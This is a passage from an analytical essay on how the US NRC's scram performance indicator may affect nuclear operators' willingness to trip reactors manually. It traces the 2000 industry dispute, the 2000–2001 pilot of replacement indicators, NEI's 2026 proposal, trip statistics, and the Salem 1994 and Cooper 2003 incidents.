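On 13 March 2000, less than three weeks before the system was due to start, NEI wrote to the NRC asking it to stop counting manual scrams so that the indicator would not discourage operators from tripping a reactor. The commissioners were about to vote on Travers's paper, and their votes, in the NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000), show how they reacted to the letter.

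| Commissioner | Date of vote | Position on manual scrams |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Merrifield | 22 March | Count them; deal with the concern quickly, but through the formal process for changing indicators |
| Richard Meserve (chairman) | 27 March | Count them for now; expedite a review and recommend changes promptly |
| Greta Dicus | 28 March | Agreed with Meserve |
| Nils Diaz | 28 March | Supported Merrifield's approach; look at what leads an operator to trip |
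| Edward McGaffigan | 11 April | Count them at the start; have the staff consider the issue further with outside parties |

Meserve noted that NEI's representative had not mentioned the possible disincentive to manual trips at a public meeting a few days before the letter. He understood that the people who developed the indicators, from companies and elsewhere, had discussed it at length and had not considered it meaningful. Licensees also seemed to disagree about whether it mattered in practice. He was reluctant to change the indicator so close to the start, partly because the staff would also have had to reset its thresholds.

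Merrifield had looked into the question more than any of his colleagues. He had raised it about a year earlier at a Commission meeting, where representatives of the NRC staff, NEI and the Union of Concerned Scientists all agreed that manual and automatic scrams posed the same risk. None of them expressed concern about unintended consequences. He had since asked many managers on his visits to nuclear plants, and people from public interest groups, and had heard no such concern, so NEI's letter surprised him.

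Merrifield's inquiries were the nearest thing to a survey on whether counting manual trips discourages them. But he was one of the industry's five chief regulators, and by his account the people he asked at the plants were managers. A manager who suspected that his crews might put off a trip to protect a score had little reason to tell him so. The point about risk is a good reason to regard a manual trip as evidence of an upset, but operators could still behave differently once manual trips count toward the indicator.

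Diaz had worried about this independently of NEI. He wrote that he had been saying for several years that the staff should take care not to restrict operators' safety actions merely by counting manual scrams. He wanted the emphasis to be on the causes that lead an operator to trip the reactor. He also wanted the staff to make clear to companies that they were responsible for safety actions "PIs [performance indicators] or no PIs", and that the NRC would weigh such actions, "or lack thereof", in its overall evaluation of a plant. A company that let a crew wait too long would then risk a worse outcome than a counted scram. This policy could counteract the incentive to wait, provided that inspectors could recognise a late trip.

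On 28 March 2000, the Commission's secretary conveyed its decision to start the new system "without delay or alteration" (Vietti-Cook, *Staff Requirements*, 2000). The staff had already begun discussing manual scrams with the industry, and the commissioners gave them until 31 May to report possible solutions.

### The industry's leaders join in

NRC staff met NEI and five utilities on 13 April. Papers attached to the minutes by Spector (2000), *Reactor Oversight Process Initial Implementation Public Meeting*, list 178 scrams at power at US reactors in 1998 and 1999 combined, 111 automatic and 67 manual. Excluding manual scrams would therefore have cut the industry's total by 38%. But with roughly 100 reactors in service, even the full total averaged less than one scram per reactor a year, against a threshold of three.

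The papers also included a draft charter for a task force on a replacement indicator. According to the draft, the existing indicators "could have the potential" to inhibit an operator from tripping a reactor by hand, because the operator would want to avoid exceeding a threshold. The draft contained no example of this. The task force was to find a substitute without that potential. The steps listed in the charter included obtaining the NRC's agreement, so the industry probably drafted it.

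On 19 May the heads of three industry bodies wrote jointly to Meserve about the use of manual scrams. Vietti-Cook (2000), acknowledging the letter, identified them as Joe Colvin, president of NEI; James Rhodes, chairman of INPO; and Zack Pate, by then chairman of WANO. Their signatures carried a lot of weight because the three bodies together represented almost everyone who ran a nuclear plant. The three judgements were not fully independent, however, as Pate had been making the argument since 1985 and WANO had taken its indicator from INPO.

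The NRC's *Use of Manual Scrams as Part of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process* (2008), a public listing of the correspondence, dates the agency's answer to 22 June 2000. The staff had held another public meeting on 14 June, and Spector's summary, *Reactor Oversight Process Summary of Public Meeting Held on June 14, 2000* (2000), has an NEI proposal for new indicators attached.

In October 2000 the NRC announced a pilot test of substitute indicators in *RIS 00-021*. According to the notice, some industry representatives thought that counting manual scrams could send the wrong message to managers and operators and might lead to a non-conservative decision during an event that warranted a manual scram. Pate had made nearly the same argument to the NRC's chairman in November 1986, when he said that a strong focus on scrams would send the wrong message to middle managers and working-level staff.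 The notice did not cite an incident to support the concern.

### Senior people and operators

In December 2000, Don Hickman, the NRC staff member in charge of the indicators, told a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that advises the agency, that the fear of discouraging manual trips came from "a few high level people" in the industry. George Apostolakis, a member of the panel, said he had seen letters of complaint from very senior people, but that operators and other experienced staff dismissed the issue in meetings he attended (NRC, *Subcommittee on Plant Operations*, 2000).

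Frank Gillespie of the NRC staff said that the industry was divided. Several very large utilities had objected, most notably Southern Company. Others, including Dave Garchow, had told the NRC that it was not a major problem, because their operators were trained to do the right thing and the threshold allowed three scrams.

Operators' experience of tripping reactors gives their answers weight, but they were asked to predict their own behaviour, and few professionals would tell a regulator's advisers that a score might make them hesitate over a safety action. Senior managers know less about what happens during an upset but more about the pressure that reaches the control room, some of which they apply themselves. Southern Company acted on its complaint by volunteering six reactors for the pilot test.

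Hickman also told the subcommittee that companies set internal limits below the NRC's thresholds, and that each layer of management added a lower one, until they wanted no events at all. Gillespie explained that managers did not want to have already used up one or two events if something else went wrong six months later. This practice weakens Garchow's point about the three allowed scrams. Under the NRC's formula alone, there is little incentive to avoid a trip at a reactor with no recent scrams, but if the company's own limit is one scram, the pressure begins with the first.

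Hickman also told the subcommittee that the NRC had monitored manual scrams for years, and that they had fallen by only 20% or 30% while automatic scrams had fallen steeply. He took this to mean that operators were still tripping reactors when they needed to. But the NRC's earlier indicator and INPO's both excluded manual scrams throughout that period, so the figures are little help in predicting what crews would do once manual trips counted against the plant.

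### Whether anyone cited a case

Nobody on either side of these exchanges named an event in which an operator had delayed a scram to protect an indicator. The subcommittee did hear about similar behaviour involving the indicator for unplanned power changes. Hickman thought that some companies had waited out that indicator's 72-hour window, or had cut power by just under 20% in the hope of fixing the fault without a change that counted.

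Gillespie was more cautious about the same indicator. He said NRC inspectors had not seen this happen and the staff had no specific instances to analyse, only anecdotes: "it's almost like every utility talks about another utility would do it." The subcommittee's chairman, John Sieber, replied that they did not need any instances, because logic suggested the indicator could work against safety in some situations.

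The best-documented case of a performance measure affecting behaviour at a plant came from INPO in 1989 and concerned maintenance. An NRC regional office had pressed one station to reduce its backlog of maintenance work orders. Staff became reluctant to submit new requests, and when an INPO team inspected the plant, an exceptionally large share of the defects it found were missing from the work-order system. The NRC did not dispute this, but called the company's reaction inappropriate. It added that its own staff had found plants manipulating measures of this type, especially where the plants had set goals and compared themselves with one another.

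Both examples involve slow decisions. A manager has days to decide whether to reduce power on Thursday or Saturday, and a technician who doesn't write up a leaking valve is under no time pressure. An operator deciding whether to trip a reactor may have two minutes, which leaves much less time to consider an indicator, although a general feeling that scrams are bad could still affect the decision. The evidence that performance indicators distort behaviour at nuclear plants therefore applies best to precautionary trips where the crew has an hour or more to decide.

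The lack of a named case also provides limited reassurance, because scram counts don't record delays. If a crew waits and the problem clears, no scram is counted. If a crew waits and the protection system acts, the count includes an automatic trip but not the reason for the wait, which an investigator can learn only by asking the operators. Taylor's staff wrote in 1989 that their reviews of these events did look for operators who had failed to trip promptly when conditions called for it, so the NRC had some chance of noticing a late trip. To establish that a scram target was the reason, it would have needed an operator to admit it.

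## The 2000–2001 pilot test and later changes to the indicators

Nobody could name a case of an operator delaying a trip to keep the scram count low, so the NRC and the industry ran a trial. They wanted an indicator that would capture the same upsets as the scram count without giving crews a reason to avoid a manual trip. Volunteer plants reported data on a candidate indicator from October 2000 to March 2001. A year later, the NRC announced that it would keep the existing indicator.

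### From scrams to shutdowns

An early version of the candidate is in a draft of 12 April 2000, which Spector attached to the minutes of the next day's public meeting. The drafters proposed counting "unplanned plant shutdowns", meaning rapid shutdowns required by problems in the reactor and its cooling system or in the turbine, generator, feedwater and other equipment on the steam side. A shutdown was rapid if the plant stopped producing power and the reactor was subcritical within 30 minutes of someone identifying the problem. Such shutdowns would count whether the protection system or an operator had inserted the rods.

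The draft's list of problems closely matched the causes of the 178 scrams in 1998 and 1999. Of those, 120 started outside the reactor's own systems, most often in the main steam system and turbine (37), the feedwater system (34) or the generator and electrical supply (30). The drafters apparently meant to count equipment trouble regardless of how the crew responded, which was a sensible answer to the industry's complaint.

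The 30-minute limit undid much of this. If a crew noticed rising turbine vibration at 10:00 and tripped the reactor at 10:05, the shutdown would have counted. If the crew investigated until 10:31 and then tripped the reactor, it would not have counted. Under the existing scram count, waiting improves a plant's score only if the trouble goes away, but under the April draft, waiting half an hour would have improved it even if the crew still had to trip the reactor.

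By October the NRC and the industry had changed both the time limit and when it started. In its notice announcing the pilot, the NRC defined an unplanned reactor shutdown as one in which an unplanned addition of negative reactivity, by any means and in response to abnormal conditions, took the reactor from criticality to a shutdown mode within 15 minutes. The 15 minutes began when the crew or the protection system started to insert negative reactivity, so the time a crew took to decide no longer affected the count. The formula, the factor of 7,000 and the minimum of 2,400 critical hours were the same as for scrams.

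A manual trip puts the rods in within seconds, so it counted as before unless the crew had begun inserting rods at least a quarter of an hour earlier. The replacement therefore left unchanged the penalty on a precautionary trip from steady power, which is largest when the need for the trip is most doubtful. The only other shutdowns it treated the same as trips were very fast ones, such as those made by driving the rods in quickly without tripping. This made little difference, because few crews would take a large reactor from full power to shutdown in a quarter of an hour without tripping it.

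The proposal makes more sense as an answer to the complaint that counting manual scrams sent the wrong message. An indicator called "shutdowns" at least avoids naming the action that the industry wanted operators to feel free to take. But the new name probably would not have reassured control room operators, since they would soon have learned that their trips still counted.

### How the pilot worked

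Under the April draft, eight to ten plants were to take part in the trial, and a new indicator was expected by January 2001. The volunteer plants submitted monthly figures for October 2000 to March 2001, sending the first batch in December and the last in April. Both NRC notices named 12 stations with 21 reactors: FitzPatrick, Salem, Hope Creek, Shearon Harris, Farley, Vogtle, Hatch, Dresden, Prairie Island, Palo Verde, Diablo Canyon and Fort Calhoun. In reporting the results, the NRC (2002) referred to "13 pilot plants", which matches neither number. The list of 21 reactors is more reliable because the agency printed it twice.

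The plants reported data on two candidate replacement indicators. One was the shutdown count. The other, "unplanned reactor shutdowns with loss of normal heat removal", was meant to replace an indicator for scrams in which the plant lost its usual means of removing heat from the reactor. The NRC set no thresholds for the trial data but expected to use the existing ones if it adopted the replacements.

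A working group of NRC managers and staff, NEI managers and senior industry representatives refined the proposals, drew up five criteria and judged the data against them, so the industry took part in the evaluation.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Differences between the shutdown count and the scram count | The same eight scrams under both; 13 of the 92 scrams of 2000 would probably have escaped the shutdown count |
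| Whether the two heat-removal indicators matched each other and past rates | Two events under the replacement, none under the existing rules, 2.42 expected |
| Accurate reporting with little need for clarification | Not achieved |
| Less potential for unintended consequences, and no new ones | Not achieved |
| Little change in the burden of reporting | No increase in itself, but one clarification that the replacement needed could have added some |

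### Eight scrams and thirteen more

The volunteers reported the same eight scrams under either definition, but so small a sample is only weak evidence in the replacement's favour. NRC staff reviewed the event reports on all the scrams of 2000 before the pilot and concluded that plants would probably have left 13 of the 92, about 14%, out of the new count. If the replacement missed scrams at that rate, there would still be about a 30% chance that it caught all eight in the pilot, so the staff were right to give more weight to their review of the 92.

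The NRC did not describe the 13 scrams, but the 15-minute limit suggests how a plant could have left one out. A crew might respond to a failing pump by gradually inserting rods to lower power, then trip the reactor 20 minutes later when the pump stops. Because this shutdown took more than 15 minutes from the first insertion of negative reactivity, it would not have counted under the definition. But an explanatory note in the October 2000 notice included any event in which the protection system operated while the reactor was critical, unless this was part of a planned sequence. A company's reporting staff would have had to decide whether to follow the definition or the note.

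The working group found a simple clarification that would have recovered six of the 13 scrams, but it failed to write one for the other seven.

In the same example, a crew that expected to trip could improve its score by starting a slow power reduction and waiting 15 minutes before tripping. The October definition no longer rewarded crews for thinking too long, but it rewarded them for shutting down too slowly. The NRC concluded that the replacements would not reduce the potential for unintended consequences and would probably increase it. It gave no example, but the 15-minute limit is an obvious candidate.

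### What the pilot could not show

The decision to reject the replacement was sound, but it left the original concern largely unresolved. The NRC recorded the suggestion that operators might hold back a manual scram to avoid a mark against the indicator. It found that the proposed replacements "do not resolve this concern", and did not claim that the concern was baseless or had been settled.

The trial could not have shown whether a scoring rule changes what crews do, because the NRC went on grading the volunteer plants by the existing indicators. A manual trip at Salem or Farley in January 2001 added a scram to the same public record as it would have a year earlier. The pilot data show how the two definitions classify the same events. To test for an effect on crews, the NRC would have had to change the rule that applied to some of them. Even a full switch to the replacement would have told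 it little, since a prompt manual trip counted under both definitions. The obvious comparison was with a count of automatic scrams only, which the October notice did not offer.

The trial was also far too small to detect a change in behaviour. Manual scrams made up 38% of the total in 1998 and 1999, and at that rate about three of the trial's eight scrams would have been manual. If counting manual trips deterred a third of them, six months at 21 reactors would produce about two instead of three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

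In 1998 and 1999 the roughly 100 US reactors had about one manual scram per reactor every three years. By a rough calculation, the NRC would have needed some 350 reactor-years of data under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third fall in that rate at the usual 5% significance level. With half the fleet on a total count and half on an automatic-only count, that would have taken about seven years. Even then the NRC would have learned only about manual trips in general, most of which may not be precautionary.

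A simulator study would have been quicker. According to a draft attached to Spector's summary of a June 2000 meeting, NRC rules already required crews to take an annual operating test that included simulated emergencies. Examiners could have recorded how long crews waited to trip the reactor in deliberately ambiguous scenarios. But a simulator trip does not count on the plant's public record, and crews have good reason to be cautious during an examination. A simulator study would therefore probably have missed any tendency of the indicators to discourage manual trips.

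The NRC nevertheless still relies on the pilot to justify leaving the scram indicator unchanged. Its technical basis document cites the industry's concern about manual trips, the six-month test and the replacement's tendency to miss scrams. The pilot gave a good reason to reject that replacement, but it could not support any broader conclusion.

### The 72-hour rule

The power-change indicator still has its own time limit. It counts a change of more than 20% of full power only if the plant begins it less than 72 hours after discovering an abnormal condition.

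The limit was meant to separate power reductions forced by a fault from those a plant can schedule. According to an industry paper attached to Spector's June summary, the original version depended on whether a plant needed to respond before the weekend, which could mean anything from one day to five. The industry proposed three days as a reasonable time to brief operators and maintenance crews, check for spare parts and schedule the work.

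The November 2001 edition of the Nuclear Energy Institute's reporting guideline gives a similar reason and adds that the 72 hours matter, "not the extent of the planning" a company did in the meantime. Suppose staff find a deteriorating pump seal at 8 a.m. on Monday and have parts, people and procedures ready by 4 p.m. on Wednesday. If they cut power then, 56 hours after discovery, the change counts. If they wait until 8 a.m. on Thursday, it does not, so the company improves its score by running the plant for 16 more hours with a known fault.

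By June 2000, the NRC had told the industry that plants might keep operating with a problem until 72 hours had passed so that the resulting power change would not count. It had asked the industry to consider counting every power change, which would remove the reason to wait, and raising the threshold to compensate for the higher count.

The industry argued that counting every power change would mostly record routine work. An NEI task force collected data on power changes above 20% from about half the industry for 1996 to 1998. Pressurised-water reactors averaged 11.6 changes each over the three years, and boiling-water reactors, whose operators regularly lower power to rearrange the control rods, averaged 27.7. The task force judged that 34% of the changes at pressurised-water reactors and 51% at boiling-water reactors were legitimate operations that the indicator was not meant to count.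 One threshold could not suit both designs, and exceptions for each would have made the rules even longer. The paper also raised the industry's own concern that companies might put off preventive maintenance to avoid adding to the count.

These were fair objections, and the NRC kept the 72 hours. The paper also argued that there was "no firm evidence" that plants were managing the indicator in the way that either side feared. NEI's proposal to replace the scram indicator, which was among the papers for the same meeting, was based on a fear with no firmer evidence behind it. The industry treated the lack of evidence as a reason to leave the power-change indicator alone, but still wanted to replace the scram indicator. The NRC was about as inconsistent in the opposite direction, since it worried that plants would wait out a 72-hour clock but was more willing to trust crews' decisions about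 manual trips. The NRC's position is partly defensible because a power reduction, unlike most trips, is a slow decision.

No rule neatly separates forced shutdowns and power reductions from planned ones. An indicator based on time rewards people for waiting, and one based on intention leads to arguments about what they intended. The scram indicator depends on whether the crew planned the trip as part of a normal operation, which is why the NRC and NEI were still negotiating the meaning of "unplanned" in 2024. Counting every shutdown and power reduction avoids both problems, but it treats a power reduction for a routine valve test the same as one caused by a failed pump.

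The guideline lets companies avoid some counts without any delay. If a plant repairs another fault during a power reduction it had already scheduled, the extra repair does not count, even if that fault alone would have required a 20% cut. This encourages managers to combine jobs in one reduction, which is good practice, but it may also tempt them to leave a newly found fault until the next scheduled reduction.

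### From lost heat removal to complications

The pilot's most useful result concerned the indicator for scrams with loss of normal heat removal. Based on past rates, the NRC expected about 2.4 such scrams at the pilot plants in six months. The plants reported two under the trial definition and none under the existing one, although the existing indicator should have included both.

The NRC called two events against an average of 2.42 a good correlation. That is generous, because with an average of 2.42, chance alone would produce zero to five events about 96% of the time. The stronger evidence is that the rules then in force missed two real events at the plants. The NRC and the industry had noticed problems with the definition before the pilot began, and they put a revised one into the guideline from 1 January 2002.

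The normal route for removing heat runs from the reactor or its steam generators to the main condenser and back through the feedwater system. Under the revised definition, a plant had lost this route if, for example, all feedwater flow stopped or the condenser lost too much vacuum to work, and operators could not easily restore the route from the control room without diagnosis or repair. A crew could choose another way of cooling the reactor without adding to the count, as long as the normal route was still available.

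The definition was harder on crews that closed the main steam isolation valves to isolate a steam leak. That closure counted, but closing the valves to control how fast the reactor cooled did not, provided the crew could easily reopen them. A crew that had just tripped the reactor and closed the valves to protect people from escaping steam could therefore have an ordinary scram recorded as a more serious one. Precautionary trips raise much the same problem, though neither the NRC nor the industry seems to have given this case much attention. It may matter less, because a crew facing a steam leak knows exactly why it has to act.

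The guideline also counted an event as a loss of heat removal if the crew tripped the reactor by hand because feedwater trouble looked like a total loss of flow, even if no automatic signal had yet appeared. The crew got no credit for tripping while more water was left in the steam generators.

Arguments continued under the new wording, and plants kept asking the NRC for rulings on particular events. In July 2007 the agency replaced the indicator with one for unplanned scrams with complications. The complications include loss of main feedwater, the start of emergency injection, and trouble controlling the nuclear reaction or supplying power to emergency equipment. According to the NRC's announcement, a scram counts if it meets any one of the criteria.

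| | Loss of normal heat removal (2000–2007) | Complications (since 2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 12 quarters | 4 quarters |
| Turns white above | 2 events | 1 event |
| Turns yellow and red above | 10 and 20 events | no such bands |

The shorter period changed which plants the indicator flagged. A reactor with three qualifying scrams spaced 15 months apart would have turned white under the old indicator but stays green under the new one. Two in the same spring now turn a reactor white, though it would have stayed green before. The NRC expected the new indicator to bring extra attention to about as many plants as the old one.

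Before adopting the new indicator, NRC staff tested it on past events. It flagged every scram between 2003 and mid-2004 that the agency's accident precursor programme had identified as raising the risk of core damage, and every scram between 2005 and mid-2006 that had led to a special inspection, wherever the records held enough information to judge. Applied to scram data from 1995 to 2000, it would have turned white for about 5% of the industry. These checks support using the indicator to detect serious scrams, but they don't show how crews would behave under it, since none of those crews knew they would be scored on complications.

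### NEI's proposal of April 2026

NEI now wants to abolish the complications indicator. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written for NEI, Riti (2026) argues that this indicator adds nothing because the main scram indicator already counts every unplanned scram, manual or automatic, with or without complications. NRC inspectors also follow up every unplanned scram and can assess the risk of a serious one by other means.

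The white paper also makes several smaller points. The threshold identifies plants that differ from their peers and has no direct link to estimated risk. The criteria fit some designs poorly, including the AP1000, a newer reactor with passive safety systems. Since 2022, four of the eight questions that plants have formally put to the NRC about interpreting the indicators have concerned this one, an average of about one a year.

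The claim that the indicator does not affect the NRC's response "beyond actions already triggered" is too strong. Two scrams in 8,000 critical hours give a value of 1.75 on the main indicator, well inside green. If both had complications, the second indicator turns white, the reactor moves to Column 2 of the Action Matrix, and the company has to prepare for a supplemental inspection. NEI could correctly point out that inspectors would have looked into both events anyway and could have issued a white finding if they deserved one. But that finding would depend on a judgement about each event, while the indicator's effect is automatic, and the NRC set up the indicators partly to rely less on such judgements.

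Abolishing the indicator would also remove the only part of the scoring that favours a prompt trip over a late one when the reactor is likely to trip anyway. A crew that waited and had a complicated scram would score the same as a crew that tripped early and recovered easily. Riti mentions concerns about "operator decision making" only as a past problem with the heat-removal indicator, and does not consider whether its successor gives crews a useful incentive.

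In 2000, NEI asked the NRC to stop counting manual scrams, according to the votes published by the NRC (2000). But in 2026, NEI presents their inclusion as a strength of the same indicator and as the reason the NRC can do without another indicator. The white paper lists the notices of the 2000–2001 pilot among its references.

The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since NEI could have disliked the rule, lost the argument and later correctly pointed out what the rule covers. Twenty-six years of experience may also have convinced the industry that its crews trip the reactor when they should. But NEI would be unlikely to recommend relying more heavily on the total count if it still believed that the count made operators hesitate. The white paper is therefore some evidence that the fear has faded among the people who pressed it hardest. It is weaker evidence about whether the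 fear was ever justified, because both positions serve NEI's interests. In 2000 it asked the NRC to count fewer events against its members, and in 2026 it is asking for one fewer indicator on which they can be rated white.

The political setting has also changed. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and an executive order of May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. Riti cites both. An argument about duplication was likely to be better received in 2026 than one about operator psychology.

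### The NRC's wider review

According to the NRC's February 2026 paper to the commissioners, the staff had planned to respond to these instructions by first designing a new set of indicators that covered more of each area of safety, and then cutting the inspections that the new indicators made unnecessary. Soon after the staff began meeting with the industry about this plan, they concluded that a wholesale revision would not bring the expected benefits. Companies had told them that the NRC already had access to enough plant data to decide where to inspect without new indicators.

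The staff left the indicators for case-by-case review and turned to inspections, which led to the cuts that the NRC (2026) announced on 26 March. Morgan Lewis reports that the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, had called the oversight process "a living program" in his vote, one that the NRC could adjust in response to its own assessments and trends in plant performance.

In arguing for fewer inspections, the staff cited the fall in scrams and a drop of about 60% over 25 years in the annual number of accident precursor events. The scram count is thus now used both to grade individual reactors and, as a fleet total, to help justify how much the NRC inspects all of them. With fewer routine inspection hours, the NRC has fewer chances to notice a crew that waited too long to trip the reactor, and a scram count cannot reveal such a delay.

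The NRC's *Performance Indicator Program* allows any interested party to submit a white paper proposing a general change to the indicators. The paper goes to a working group of NRC staff and industry representatives that meets in public. The complications indicator stays in force unless the NRC approves NEI's request. NEI proposes to put any change into effect through a formal question and answer until the next edition of the guideline.

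An NRC inspector could use the same rules to reopen the question from 2000. They include, as an example of useful feedback, an inspector's recommendation to change an indicator "to address possible unintended consequences". An inspector who saw a crew hesitate over a trip could make such a recommendation without waiting for NEI.

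## What trip records and incident reports show

If counting manual trips made crews hesitate, there should be evidence of it in plants' yearly trip totals or in the reports that investigators write after an upset. The totals are easy to find but hard to interpret. The incident reports are much more detailed, but they cover few events, and the investigators rarely asked about performance indicators.

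### The long fall in scrams

US reactors had 285 manual and automatic scrams in 1988 and 48 in 2019, according to a chart in NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). NEI is a trade body making a case for its members, but its totals agree closely with other counts. It reports 180 for 1998 and 1999 together, compared with 178 in Spector's papers, and its 92 for 2000 matches the NRC's figure.

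The NRC's *Performance Indicators for Operating Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* covered 113 reactors in 1989, and the average reactor scrammed more than twice that year. By 2019, the average reactor scrammed about once every two years. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a running online log of events reported to the NRC, shows the decline continuing, with an average of 41 scrams a year over the five years to 2025 and 19 so far in 2026.

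About four-fifths of the fall in scrams between 1988 and 2019 came before the end of 2000. Scrams fell by roughly 9% a year up to 2000 and by 3% a year afterwards. The NRC's indicator excluded manual trips for nearly all of the earlier period, so a penalty on them cannot explain most of the improvement. NEI credits better equipment management, including INPO's campaign against single components whose failure can trip a plant.

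The totals since 2000 are less reassuring. Everyone wanted the total to fall, but suppressed manual trips would also lower it. There is also no clear step in the yearly figures when the rule changed. There were 92 scrams in 2000, 90 in 2001, 73 in 2002 and 113 in 2003, the highest since 1996. Swings that large would hide a few missing manual trips.

### The manual share

Better equipment should reduce manual and automatic trips in roughly equal proportion. If crews became reluctant to trip by hand, the manual share of scrams should therefore have fallen after April 2000.

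| Period | Scrams | Automatic | Manual | Manual share | Did the NRC's indicator count manual trips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–1999 | 178 | 111 | 67 | 37.6% | No |
| 2011–2026 | 779 | 464 | 315 | 40.4% | Yes |

Automatic trips fell from about 56 to 29 a year and manual trips from about 34 to 20, so the manual share of trips rose slightly. The earlier figures come from Spector and the later ones from NukeWorker.

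This is mild evidence against a large effect. If the new rule had deterred a third of all manual trips, the manual share would have dropped to about 29% had the trouble cleared without a trip every time, or to 25% had the protection system tripped the reactor every time instead. No drop close to that size occurred.

The figures in the table don't rule out a smaller effect, because precautionary trips are only some of the manual ones. If they made up a quarter of manual trips and the rule deterred half of them, the manual share of scrams would have dropped only to between 33% and 35%. The earlier period had just 178 scrams, so the change in the share has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and a true fall of that size could still produce these figures.

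The definitions also differ. NRC staff have compiled their scram list since 2011 by reading event reports and judging whether the reactor was critical, whether the shutdown was planned and whether it was a response to a degraded condition. According to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*, the list overlaps considerably with the scrams that plants report for the indicator, but some events on it may not count toward the indicator. These doubtful cases are probably mostly manual, since planned shutdowns do not use automatic trips. The manual share in the later data may therefore be slightly too high for a fair comparison.

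More seriously, neither set of figures covers 2000 to 2010, when a change in crews' behaviour would have been easiest to see. By 2011, the equipment, written procedures and training had also had a decade to change.

### Why the share cannot settle it

Equipment changes alone could have hidden a moderate effect. In 1998 and 1999, 22 of the 178 scrams were trips of the protection system's own logic. In a separate analysis, Idaho National Laboratory found that such trips were the largest group after feedwater events, and that the vast majority happened during maintenance or testing. In five of the 16 such trips it examined, part of the trip logic had already tripped without anyone knowing, so one more signal shut the reactor down before the crew could trip it manually.

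If plants had eliminated all 22 of these trips, and all of them were automatic, the manual share would have risen to 43% without any change in behaviour. If the new rule had also deterred one manual trip in eight, the share would be between 38% and 40%, almost exactly the recorded share. The records are therefore consistent both with crews tripping as readily as ever and with crews having become noticeably more reluctant.

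Procedures can raise or lower the share of trips that are manual. When a company adds a written trip condition, some trips that would have been automatic become manual, but none of these extra manual trips is precautionary. Simulator training may have the same effect if it teaches crews to trip the reactor when they see it approaching a limit.

A better test needs records of individual trips. For Idaho National Laboratory's *Rates of Initiating Events at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants 1988–2002* (2003), analysts used the report of each trip to assign the trip to one of 48 initial faults. They also flagged trips that operators made by hand after the fault had begun, and kept this information for future studies. For a single fault, such as a partial loss of feedwater, a researcher could compare how often crews tripped the reactor ahead of the protection system in the years before and after April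 2000. This would control for changes in the mix of faults, but not for changes in procedures.

Comparing reactors near the threshold with others would be a sharper test. If the count discourages manual trips, they should be rarer relative to automatic trips at reactors that already have three scrams on record than at other reactors in the same year. Both groups would have similar training and industry guidance. The event list in the NRC's *Scram Status and Trends Since 2011* is public, so anyone could try this for recent years. The comparison would be difficult because few reactors now come near the threshold, and plants with many scrams may also have unusual equipment trouble.

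The other sign of hesitation is an automatic trip after a long warning. Event reports often give the times of both the first alarm and the trip. If crews had become more hesitant, the gap before automatic trips should have lengthened after 2000. At Callaway in April 2020 the gap was about two minutes, too short to suggest that anybody was thinking about the scram count, though other crews have had longer.

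### Salem 1: marsh grass in the cooling water

Salem draws river water through screens and pumps it through a condenser, which turns the turbine's exhaust steam back into water. In the spring of 1994, marsh grass kept clogging the screens. On 7 April, Unit 1 was running at about 75% of full power with one of its six circulating-water pumps out of service. At 10:16 that morning, the remaining pumps began to trip as their screens clogged, until only one was running.

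The crew decided to cut power and take the turbine off line while keeping the reactor critical. They began reducing load by 1% a minute and eventually increased the rate to 8% a minute. The automatic rod control system was out of service, awaiting a final test scheduled for that day. The NRC sent an inspection team the next day. Martin (1994), the head of the NRC's regional office, later reported in *Salem 1 Augmented Inspection Team (AIT) Findings* that even the automatic system could not have held the coolant temperature steady at 8% a minute without the operators' help.

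Few people were left in the control room because managers had sent operators to help restore the cooling water and the senior shift supervisor had gone to the turbine building, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 94-90* (1994). The shift supervisor then told the operator at the reactor controls to go and transfer electrical loads. Boron that the crew had injected earlier was still taking effect, so reactor power kept falling with nobody at the controls. It fell to about 7%, and the coolant temperature dropped below the minimum at which the plant's licence allowed the reactor to be critical.

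The supervisor withdrew some control rods himself, then told the operator, who was fairly inexperienced, to raise power, without specifying how far or how fast. Because power had been below 10%, the protection system had reinstated a lower trip limit of 25%. The operator was still withdrawing rods when power reached that limit and the reactor tripped automatically at 10:47.

The trip started a much longer upset. A pressure wave in the steam lines produced a false reading of high steam flow for about 30 milliseconds. That reading and the low coolant temperature together triggered the emergency injection of water into the reactor system. The water filled the pressuriser, the tank whose steam space normally cushions changes in pressure, and its relief valves then opened more than 300 times. A second injection followed at 11:26, and the plant stayed on alert until that evening. The fuel was undamaged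 and there was no abnormal release of radiation.

Martin attributed most of the errors before the trip to missing guidance. Management had not told operators explicitly when to trip the turbine or the reactor, so they tried to use their normal procedures. The alarm procedure for very poor condenser vacuum contained the wrong turbine trip setpoint. Earlier successes had probably also encouraged the crew. During past grass intrusions, special teams at the intake had usually cleared the screens in time, and once a crew had taken the turbine off line and held the reactor at low power without further trouble.

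Neither NRC document mentions a scram indicator or pressure to keep generating. In notes on possible violations, however, NRC staff wrote that their overriding concern was management's failure to give operators the guidance, equipment and staffing to handle what had become daily upsets.

The 1994 scoring rule makes this case especially hard to explain by the theory that the count deters manual trips. A manual trip at 10:40 would not have counted in the NRC's indicator or in INPO's, whereas the automatic trip at 10:47 counted in both. The count therefore gave the crew a reason to trip the reactor by hand, but they kept it running. The official consequences of a scram were also milder then. According to the NRC, the head of its staff had told employees in February 1988 not to take regulatory action on indicator results alone or use them to rank plants. Pate's broader theory, that people who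 keep hearing that scrams are bad become reluctant to make any kind, could still apply. However, nothing in Martin's account supports it, and the missing guidance is enough to explain why the crew kept the reactor running.

Before allowing a restart, the NRC required better procedures for loss of condenser vacuum and for turbine trips, and training on the event's lessons. That summer, lightning knocked out all of Unit 1's circulating-water pumps, and NRC inspectors concluded that the operators had responded appropriately. One good response after the changes is weak evidence, but it fits the view that the April crew lacked instructions more than willingness to act.

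### Cooper: a required scram that never happened

On 7 July 2003, while the total scram count was in use, the crew of the boiling-water reactor at the Cooper plant in Nebraska faced a condition for which written procedures required a manual scram. They did not scram the reactor, and it kept running.

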